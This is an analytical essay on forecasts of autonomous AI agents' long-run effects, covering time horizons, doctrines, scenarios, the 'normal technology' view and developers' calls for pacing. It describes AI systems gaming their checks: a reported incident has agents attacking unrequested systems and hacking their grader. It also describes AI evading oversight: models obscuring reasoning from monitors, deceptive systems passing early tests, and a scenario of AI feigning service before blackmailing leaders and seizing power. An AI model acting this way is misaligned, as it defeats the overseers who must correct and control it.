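# Long-run outcomes of autonomous AI agents, and how far to trust developers' forecasts of them

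## What is being predicted, and by whom

An autonomous AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and making decisions without a person approving each one. A few developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, train the most capable models that agents run on. The heads of these companies have made many of the best-known predictions about the long-run effects of agents. Academics, campaigners, think tanks, forecasters and governments have made others. The predictions range from slow, familiar economic change to great abundance, rule by a small group, or the end of human control. Developers see their systems before outsiders do but also make money from them, so it is hard to know how far to trust their predictions.

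### What an agent does

A chatbot stops after answering a question, but an agent, as described in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), selects an intermediate step, acts, examines the result and continues.

Suppose a manager at an online shop types, "Some Irish customers are paying the wrong tax. Find out why and fix it." The manager has chosen the goal, and nobody approves the agent's steps as it works. The agent searches the shop's code for the tax calculation, then pulls a week of orders from the database. Every order with the wrong tax contains children's shoes, which Ireland taxes at zero. The agent changes the rule and runs the shop's automatic tests. One fails because gift vouchers use the same rule, so the agent rewrites the change and reruns the tests until they all pass. It then sends the new code to an engineer for review or, if the shop has given it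 permission, puts the code live and refunds the customers.

Autonomy in this sense depends on engineering and permissions, and implies nothing about consciousness. Sienicki and Sienicki also separate the freedom people grant a system from how reliably the system uses it. A company can give wide permissions to an agent that handles long tasks badly, or closely supervise a very capable one.

The usual measure for agents is the "50% time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines it as the time people need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published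 on November 20, gives METR's newest results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

An agent with a one-week time horizon still fails about half of week-long tasks. Agents do best on tasks where a computer can check the answer. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

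### How much changes, and who is in control

Long-run predictions differ mainly on how much agents will change the world and on who will be in control afterwards.

How much changes depends partly on whether progress continues. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that progress to 2030 could plausibly slow or stall, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically. It could accelerate through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research faster. Forecasters often name two milestones, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all of it. Definitions of AGI vary a good deal, so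 a predicted date for it means little unless the forecaster says what would count as AGI.

The central worry about control is misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing something other than what its developers or users intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. Even if humans keep control of AI, most people could still end up worse off if very few hold that control.

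| Who is in control afterwards | Modest change | Very large change |
|---|---|---|
| People broadly, through elections, courts and markets | Agents become ordinary tools, like earlier software | Abundance, with people still choosing the direction |
| A few people | A handful of companies dominate the market for agents | One company, government or clique holds power that nobody can contest |
| No people | Hard to reach, since agents that change little control little | Loss of control, possibly followed by disempowerment, collapse or extinction |

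People often run the outcomes in the bottom right corner together as "doom". Sienicki and Sienicki pull them apart:

- **Extinction** means that no human beings are left alive. A catastrophe that killed billions would fall short of it.
- **Irreversible collapse of civilization** means that humanity permanently loses the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilization, although people may survive.
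- **Permanent disempowerment** means that humanity loses meaningful influence over its long-term course and any realistic way of getting it back. This could happen to people who are numerous, healthy and rich.

Each of these outcomes needs its own argument. People live far apart and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain how even the most isolated and self-sufficient people would die. Failing banks and power grids would not explain that. Disempowerment requires no disaster, because institutions could hand over one decision after another to AI agents for sensible reasons. The hard part is showing why people could never take those decisions back.

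Sienicki and Sienicki put the accounting into a formula. Let *C* be a civilization-scale catastrophe that AI helps to cause, and let *E* be any of the three outcomes above. Then:

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × P(*E* given *C*) + P(*E* without *C*)

They put no numbers into it. Gradual disempowerment belongs in the last term, which is easy to forget. Someone could consistently think an AI catastrophe very unlikely and a permanent loss of human influence quite likely.

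### Three doctrines

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts the public statements of experts and company heads into three schools of thought.

The *dominance doctrine* is the view that whoever first builds superintelligence will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to disarm every rival easily. Its proponents argue that once AI does AI research, a small lead will keep widening, and the leader can use it to build cyberweapons, drone swarms and missile defences that cancel out nuclear deterrence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, clearly holds this view.

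Proponents of the *extinction doctrine*, such as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, accept much the same timetable. They expect superintelligence to arrive before anyone knows how to control it, and humanity to die out or lose its power for good. They therefore disagree with the dominance school mostly on a technical question, whether a working method of control will be ready in time.

Under the *replacement doctrine*, AI takes over some or nearly all of the tasks people now do, while states, markets and property survive in recognizable form. Amadori and colleagues place Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, in this group.

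They concede that many experts straddle the boundaries, and they cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, under all three headings. He has written that a temporary lead in AI could be "parlayed into a durable advantage", and he has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10–25%. He has also written an essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, about AI defeating most diseases within a familiar political order. These views are compatible, since a person can spread probability over several futures, but they fit poorly into a scheme that assigns people to camps.

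The replacement doctrine is the most loosely defined of the three. It includes both LeCun, who says that language models cannot reach AGI, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, who expects AGI within the current US presidential term and thinks the price of labour will fall toward zero. Both expect people to stay in control, but they disagree sharply about how much will change. Concentration of power is split between two doctrines. Under dominance, it appears as a coup by whoever controls a superintelligence, and under replacement, as an economy whose owners no longer need workers.

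"Extinction" is a loose label too, because the doctrine includes futures in which people survive. Amadori and colleagues defend it by saying that extinction is the outcome the doctrine's proponents most often predict. They work at ControlAI and Conjecture, two organizations that warn of the dangers of superintelligence. Their paper also ends with a call for urgent international coordination, so their choice of the most alarming label deserves some caution.

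The numerical estimates are just as loosely defined. Amadori and colleagues reproduce a list of estimates of the risk of extinction from loss of control, running from 0% for LeCun to over 95% for Yudkowsky. The list includes Amodei's 10–25%, although he was also counting misuse by people and conflict between states. The 50% listed for Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, comes from an interview in which he was asked whether he was optimistic that humanity would find a good way forward and replied that he was "kind of 50-50". Elsewhere in the same paper, Hinton puts the chance of extinction within three decades at 10–20%. Averaging or even ranking such figures makes sense only after checking what each one measures.

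### How people write scenarios

A scenario is a story of how events could unfold, and it need not carry a probability. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, wrote five of them for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, each with two endings:

- **Plateau**: progress stalls and AI settles into useful, narrow products.
- **Big AI**: a few American companies come to dominate through capable agents.
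- **Diplomacy**: safety scares push governments into joint control of development.
- **Arms race**: the United States and China compete to the edge of war or beyond it.
- **Take-off**: AI systems improve themselves until people can no longer oversee them.

The Centre for Future Generations says the team listed 25 factors that could shape the future of AI, cut the list to nine, and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether agents can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster. The nine questions allow 512 combinations of answers. The team threw out those that looked inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest into about ten types, and drafted a year-by-year story for each. Twenty outside experts then helped revise the drafts. The team left out people with direct ties to industry to limit the influence of commercial interests.

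One discarded combination had powerful models that anyone can download but no large-scale misuse. The team dropped it because stories about misuse are more helpful to policymakers, not because they thought it unlikely. So the number of bad endings in the set is not evidence of how probable bad endings are, and the team deliberately gave no likelihoods.

The "Loss of control" ending of Take-off, in Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, shows why the distinctions between endpoints matter, because people are permanently disempowered but not extinct. In this ending, AI systems only appear to serve people, and in 2032 they kill or blackmail political and business leaders. They then build a successor that combines their conflicting goals. The remaining people are healthy and comfortable, but they are not allowed to leave protected zones whose combined area is about the size of North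 America. Their population is 220 million by 2196.

Governments write scenarios as well. The UK's Government Office for Science built five stories out of six "critical uncertainties" for GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*.

### Why detail costs probability

A forecast is a claim about the future that carries a date, a probability or both, so it can prove inaccurate. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 and her 80th about 40. By early March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and she already thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative. The measurement was rough (its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours), but readers can see what she expected and how far off she was. With enough forecasts from one person, they can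 also check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

Nobody can score a scenario in this way, but its premises can go out of date. In the Plateau scenario, progress has stalled by late 2026 and agents still lose track of long tasks, which does not match what METR measured in November.

The greater danger is that readers mistake a scenario for a forecast. Detail makes a story easier to picture, and people tend to take that ease for likelihood. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called one form of this error the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. Each event added to a story either lowers the probability of the whole or leaves it unchanged.

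Take a simplified version of the "Loss of control" story, and suppose that each step has a 70% chance *given that all the earlier steps have happened*:

| Step | Chance that the story has held so far |
|---|---|
| AI takes over most AI research | 70% |
| Competition leads developers to postpone safety work | 49% |
| The resulting systems hide goals of their own | 34% |
| Institutions let those systems run critical infrastructure | 24% |
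| The systems seize power before anyone stops them | 17% |

Each step is more likely than not, but the whole story has about one chance in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168). Multiplying the chances is valid only because of the condition in italics. If 70% were instead the chance of each event on its own, multiplying would be a mistake, because the events may share causes. The chance of all five could be as low as zero, or as high as 70% if they always occur together.

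Sceptics sometimes overlook that the arithmetic gives the probability of only one route to losing control. People could lose control by many routes, and the probability of that outcome is the chance that at least one of them happens, so the outcome need not be improbable just because one detailed story about it is.

### Dates, capabilities, benefits and harms

Developers forecast all four, and their interests bear on each differently.

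Amodei has said that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. An early date like this suits a company that needs investors now. It can also be checked soon, so a developer whose forecasts keep failing loses credibility.

Developers have the best information about capabilities because they can test models that nobody outside the company has seen. They also have products to sell, which gives them a reason to present the results favorably. Outside testers such as METR can correct developers' claims once they get access to the models.

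Forecasts of benefits are much harder to check. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggests that AI could help double the human lifespan to about 150 years. Developers have an obvious interest in such predictions, which make their product look valuable and building it look justified, and nobody will be able to confirm the result for decades.

A developer's forecast of harm can also serve its interests, even though calling its own technology dangerous may frighten customers and invite regulation. The warning advertises how powerful the technology is, and it can support regulatory capture, in which rules serve the companies they are meant to restrain, for instance because complying costs more than small rivals can afford. A warning may also be cheap talk, a statement the speaker loses nothing by making, whether or not it is true. A call for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains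 in capability so that safety work can keep up, may be cheap talk too. Holding back a profitable model is a costly signal, because it would be expensive for a company that did not believe its own warning.

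## The view that agents will change the world slowly and remain tools

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, do not sell AI models, and they expect far slower change than most heads of AI developers do. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) uses "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and it puts AI in that class. They think AI will transform the economy over decades while people and organizations stay in control. They call this their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

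They have a stake in the idea. They are turning the essay into a book, and *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced STABL, a research organization with the same outlook.

### The slowest stage sets the pace

A better model changes nothing in an office until somebody builds a product on it, the staff learn to use the product, and the office reorganizes its work. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the machine learning conference ICML, separates four stages and compares AI with electricity:

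| Stage | Electricity | AI in software |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Physicists work out the principles of electromagnetism | Developers train language models |
| Products | Inventors make electrical appliances | Companies build coding agents on the models |
| Early adoption | Factory owners swap the steam engine for an electric generator | Programmers learn to direct agents |
| Adaptation | Owners rebuild the factory around the assembly line | Barely begun; each team might one day make its own software |

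A steam-powered factory had one big engine, which drove all the machines through belts and gears. Owners who replaced it with an electric generator gained little. The gains came once they realized that electricity can go anywhere in a building and laid out the machines in the order of the work, which also meant training and hiring people differently. The economic historian Paul David, whom Narayanan and Kapoor cite, found that the productivity benefits took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison's first central power station. Narayanan expects the last stage to take decades for AI too.

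Narayanan divides a software engineer's job into deciding what to build, executing it (coding and debugging), and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the product. Execution was perhaps a third of the work even before AI. If agents make that third ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before, a project takes 70% of the old time (2/3 + 1/30). If they make it instantaneous, the project still takes 67%. The other two thirds would therefore limit an engineer to finishing at most one and a half times as many projects, however good agents become at writing code.

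Progress is slower still where errors can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better cars handle harder conditions and so collect better data. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this loop took over two decades, because the companies had to keep the cars safe on real roads at every stage. Hospitals also have reason to be cautious. A tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the software company Epic, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected doctors' own judgment that a patient had the condition.

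Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "deployment is not diffusion": a company can put a feature in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, but what matters is how long people use it and for what. People who think AI is spreading at record speed usually count users instead. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but this made up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. Both figures are now old, but the distinction between deployment and diffusion still holds.

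Electricity may be a poor guide in one respect, because an agent, unlike a generator, could do at least some of the reorganizing itself, for example by writing the code that connects it to a company's old systems. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the fast-moving scenario "AI 2027", disputes the claim of slow diffusion. Another critique, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. That seems logically right. We would expect a slow start under either view, so it doesn't favor one over the other unless there is a reason to think that the later stages must also be slow.

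### Why intelligence might not bring power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so they think AI systems acting alone should be compared with people who use AI. They see no useful sense in which the AI systems are more intelligent than those people.

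They admit that chess is an exception, since a grandmaster working with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves, but they think few important tasks are like that. They suspect that in many other tasks, trained people are already close to the limit that chance imposes. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

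Scott Alexander, who co-wrote "AI 2027", objected that evolution never selected people for their scores in forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think human forecasting ability has reached the maximum possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that he has mistaken their claim for one about biology. They expect forecasts to improve with better data and training, and they think a team with fairly simple software can extract nearly all the information there is. The disagreement is at least partly empirical, and forecasting contests could do much to settle it.

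Intelligence also has limits outside the computer. Narayanan notes that trials of a new medical treatment often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. No amount of reasoning will predict the weather precisely a year ahead. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi make a related argument about institutions in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They deny that AGI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

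All this is a good argument that even a brilliant system in a data center couldn't do whatever it liked, but a weaker argument that people will stay in charge. If a person working with an agent makes decisions only as good as the agent's own, a company may drop the person to save time and a salary. Narayanan says that a world in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would already be dystopian, whether or not the systems had good aims, and that preventing it will take hard political work. The view is therefore partly a recommendation, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call it "as much a prescription as a prediction".

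### Control by ordinary means

Narayanan and Kapoor think that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. They describe loss of control as happening in two steps: greater capability gives an AI system power, and the powerful system then acts against people. Those who fear superintelligence mostly expect the first step to happen, and work on alignment, which means trying to give AI systems aims that people would endorse. Narayanan and Kapoor would prevent the first step by not letting capable systems acquire dangerous amounts of power.

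Most of the methods they list come from older branches of engineering and law. In the online shop described earlier, they would work roughly like this:

- **Audits**: the shop tests the agent before giving it real work, and again at intervals.
- **Least privilege**: the agent gets only the access its task requires. It can read orders and propose code, but it cannot see card numbers.
- **Circuit breakers**: the system halts if refunds pass a set amount in an hour.
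- **Reversible actions**: an engineer can restore yesterday's tax rule with one command.
- **Liability**: the shop or its supplier pays for damage, which gives both a reason to bother with the other four.

The list does not include having a person approve every step. Narayanan and Kapoor think the person would end up approving steps without really checking them, or the shop would lose out to a rival that skipped the approvals.

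They expect companies to want most of this anyway, because a badly controlled agent makes expensive mistakes. Self-driving cars are their main example. Waymo was cautious and leads the market, while Cruise lost its license after taking more risks and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla was still facing lawsuits and regulators when they wrote. They believe safety partly explains these outcomes, though four companies are a small sample.

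Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media went differently. When a car hits someone, everybody can see whose car it was. It is much harder to prove that a recommendation algorithm has harmed anyone, and neither the market nor regulators did much about it. Agents will probably cause both obvious harms and harms that are hard to prove. A wrong refund leaves a record, but an audit won't show that a manager has slowly stopped understanding the business. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, and armed forces may be under more pressure than any shop to give agents wide permissions.

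The hardest case for ordinary controls is an AI system that behaves well in order to gain trust. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organizations hand over important decisions only after a system has proved itself on less important ones, so a system that took its orders absurdly literally would fail early. A deceptive system, however, would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem" and note that investigators can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch it. They may be right, but the engineering has to succeed, and least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs) would protect much less if the agent could break out of the computer system meant to contain it.

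Their policy advice follows from the same view. They favor resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb shocks, over attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few hands. For example, a model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's, but an email filter can block the phishing email that results. Some of their measures, such as releasing models openly, would make a superintelligence harder to control if one appeared. They acknowledge this and recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course.

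### More code, but not much more software

Software is the earliest test of the diffusion argument, because programmers took up AI so fast. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that AI helped to write around a third of new software functions in the United States by the end of 2024, based on an analysis of over 30 million Python contributions from about 160,000 developers. Less experienced programmers used AI most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones.

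For *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with records of when those developers used AI. They compared developers who adopted each kind of tool with similar developers. Coding activity, measured in "commits" (saved changes), rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code. The cumulative rise was 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and 180% once they also had autonomous ones.

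Most of the increase did not reach users. According to MIT Sloan, the same developers started 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases than developers without AI. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps on four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage.

They explain the pattern by weak links: human work holds back the whole chain. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can stand in for the other, is 0.25, which is low. The standard economic formula shows what such a number implies. Let *A* be AI effort, *H* human effort and *Y* output, each starting at 1, and give the two kinds of effort equal weight (a simplification made here for illustration). An elasticity of 0.25 then gives:

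*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling *A* while *H* stays at 1 raises output by 21%. Multiplying *A* by ten raises it by 26%, and even unlimited AI effort would raise it by no more than that.

These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view very well, with two reservations. Total app usage depends on how much time people have for apps, so it might stay flat even if the software got much better. More importantly, the elasticity comes from a period when people did the deciding and delivering. If agents learn to do those parts too, *H* is no longer a fixed human bottleneck and the 26% ceiling no longer applies.

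On jobs, Narayanan relies mostly on history. A decade ago Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would almost disappear within five years, but there are now more of them. The number of translators has held steady, although machine translation came close to human quality nearly ten years ago. In both cases, demand for the task grew because it became cheaper. Narayanan also says that he and Kapoor examined companies that had laid off software engineers, and that all of them were in financial trouble and found it convenient to blame AI. I am cautious about this evidence.

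Total employment in an occupation can hold steady while employers hire fewer beginners. Most of these cases also predate agents that can work alone for days.

### What the Riemann proof did to the argument

In the same keynote, in July 2026, Narayanan said that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the "Eureka moments" of great science, when someone finds a surprising connection between unrelated problems. He allowed for exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics and called his explanations hypotheses. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and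 that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid.

Narayanan's expectation looks poor after that, but he was not alone. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that, a week earlier, forecasters had still put the result at 2035.

A defender could reply that nobody yet knows whether the proof contains a Eureka moment. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." A proof in Lean is also exactly the kind of verifiable task at which Narayanan expected AI to keep improving. The reply is fair, but if a problem that mathematicians could not solve for more than 160 years counts as verifiable, then verifiable tasks include some of the hardest work people do. Yudkowsky adds that improving AI's ability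 to build AI is also a verifiable task.

Mathematics now offers a small test of the bottleneck argument. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had already urged colleagues to put less emphasis on generating proofs and more on digesting them. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a real proof has to give people understanding. Human understanding has indeed become the slow part, but automation has removed at least one other bottleneck, which was checking. Human referees could hardly have worked through 17 million lines, and computers did it within a day.

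Agents still struggle with open-ended research. Kapoor's team gave an AI system, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report from *Nature*'s publisher, gives the scores as 2 and 1 out of 6. The system ran hundreds of experiments and caught its own fabrications, but it settled on a hypothesis too early, failed to backtrack when a method did not work, and reviewed its own work too leniently. The test covered only two projects, and the graders knew that they were judging an AI's attempt at their own idea. Agents also fell short in a separate test by the research group Epoch AI, achieving at most 15% of the improvement from a method that people had discovered, according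 to Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026).

Reliability has lagged too. Narayanan reports that over about 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Standard tests give the same score to an agent that always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks and one that fails unpredictably on any task three times in ten. A company can use the first agent for the tasks it handles, but the second is nearly useless without supervision.

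In 2025, before the Riemann proof, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a breakthrough "announced tomorrow" should not make anyone more skeptical of their view, since they predict slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. Their position is consistent, and the proof does not refute it. By the same reasoning, they cannot claim support from the failures of today's agents at open-ended research, unless those failures help keep diffusion slow.

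Their position on recursive self-improvement has changed. In 2025 they said that the field was nowhere close to it and that it mattered little to their argument, though they admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. By July 2026 Narayanan said that at least some forms of it were achievable in the lab, but denied that it would suddenly put everyone out of work. Ten days before the Riemann proof, Kapoor and colleagues made measuring progress toward it the first item on their research agenda. They still expect agents to change the world only as fast as people and organizations change. They would be wrong about this only if agents took over the deciding and delivering, and companies let them.

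## The developers' view that great benefits are within reach if the risks are managed

Most heads of AI developers disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor and expect agents to take over much of the decision-making as well as the work, starting with AI research. They predict enormous benefits within years rather than decades. They also say that AI could cause a catastrophe, and that the risk depends mainly on how carefully companies build it. In 2026 several concluded that building it carefully now requires building it more slowly.

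### What changed Dario Amodei's mind

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) mostly described the benefits of what he calls "powerful AI". He repeated his definition, which sets a much higher bar than AGI, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), an essay about the risks. Powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, and works alone on tasks that take weeks. Its developer can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

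His predicted dates and his hopes have changed little this year. In January he thought powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called powerful AI likely if training models with more computing power kept producing regular improvements (the "scaling laws") for another year or two. In September he still believed AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years.

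His policy views changed much more. Through 2025 Anthropic mainly supported transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. In January Amodei still wanted only limited rules, and said that much stronger action would depend on better evidence of imminent, concrete danger. By June he thought the risks were "clearly here", mostly because Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown how much damage AI could do to cybersecurity. He now compared AI models to aircraft, and proposed that independent testers examine the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block the release of a model that did badly.

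A power to block releases does not limit how fast a company develops models for its own use. Amodei took that further step on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and gave two reasons for it:

- AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He fears that recursive self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.
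- In what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the "grader" that scored their work.

The incident did little damage, but Amodei worries about a swarm with greater abilities and equally bad aims. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

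The incident largely meets the standard of evidence he set in January, because it was a real event that METR investigated. The botnet forecast is his own extrapolation, and it will be hard to score because he predicts what a swarm *could* do. Even if the internet is still working in September 2027, only tests of the agents' hacking ability could prove him wrong.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

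1. Each developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination could be legally difficult, so it needs government support.
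3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei says that in a slowdown, developers would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. He thinks the danger would fall greatly if this gained even a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and companies spent that time on alignment. He doesn't regret rejecting a slowdown in 2023, because models then could hardly deceive anyone or act as agents. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

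*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) turns the plan into principles for a law. Amodei asks for risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing more generally. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also announced voluntary steps. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

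### From a gentle singularity to an alien mind

In June 2025, Sam Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the takeoff had already started and that living through it would probably feel "impressive but manageable". "Singularity" is an old name for the point at which technology, driven by machine intelligence, advances too fast for people to foresee. Altman wrote that systems that find novel insights would likely arrive in 2026, and that robots that do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. He expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and he welcomed the prospect of AI doing a decade's research in a year, or even a month.

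Altman said that developers first had to solve alignment. After that, the priority would be to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country held too much of it. In the essay, he wrote almost nothing about what to do if superintelligence arrived before alignment was solved.

Altman addressed that possibility in 2026. In *Built for broad benefit*, published on June 8, he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028, alongside its own researchers. They promised everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". They also wanted an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown when safety work fell behind. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, Altman said on a podcast that it was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", according to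 Semafor, and that OpenAI had stopped training the model involved.

Pachocki gave the technical case for worry in *An Alien Mind* (September 6, 2026). Based on internal results, he has a "strong expectation" that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. Meanwhile, one of OpenAI's main safety tools, monitoring the reasoning that its models write before they act, is becoming less effective. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish what the models write there, so training gives them no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in that text, and monitors can learn something by reading it. But the models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do increasingly more without writing anything down.

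Pachocki concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns become commonplace. His warning is unusually specific for a developer, and it concerns a method that OpenAI calls its primary bet. In the same essay, though, he says that OpenAI directs its research toward recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to remain at the frontier. He doubts that the field as a whole should greatly accelerate this research.

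Altman has settled on a middle position, writing in September that progress would remain rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be". According to Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he named two ways for AI to go very badly: people losing control of powerful systems, and a few people or institutions controlling them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that on November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further and asked developers to agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI may become, with safeguards in place before each step up. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve.

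Such a limit requires a way to measure how far ahead of people a system is, and Pachocki's essay suggests that this will be hard. AI surpasses people at some things and not others, and he writes that as it surpasses them at more things, it gets harder to tell exactly how capable it is. Developers could more easily agree on limits to particular abilities, such as breaking into computers.

### The other leaders

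Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chairman of Google DeepMind, wrote in July 2026 that AGI could arrive within "a few short years", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google*. In April 2025 he told the CBS program *60 Minutes* that an end to disease might be within reach in about a decade. He proposes an American-led standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. AI companies would probably have to fund it so that it could afford good staff and the computing power for large tests. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2023 that he saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, a date he had first given more than a decade earlier.

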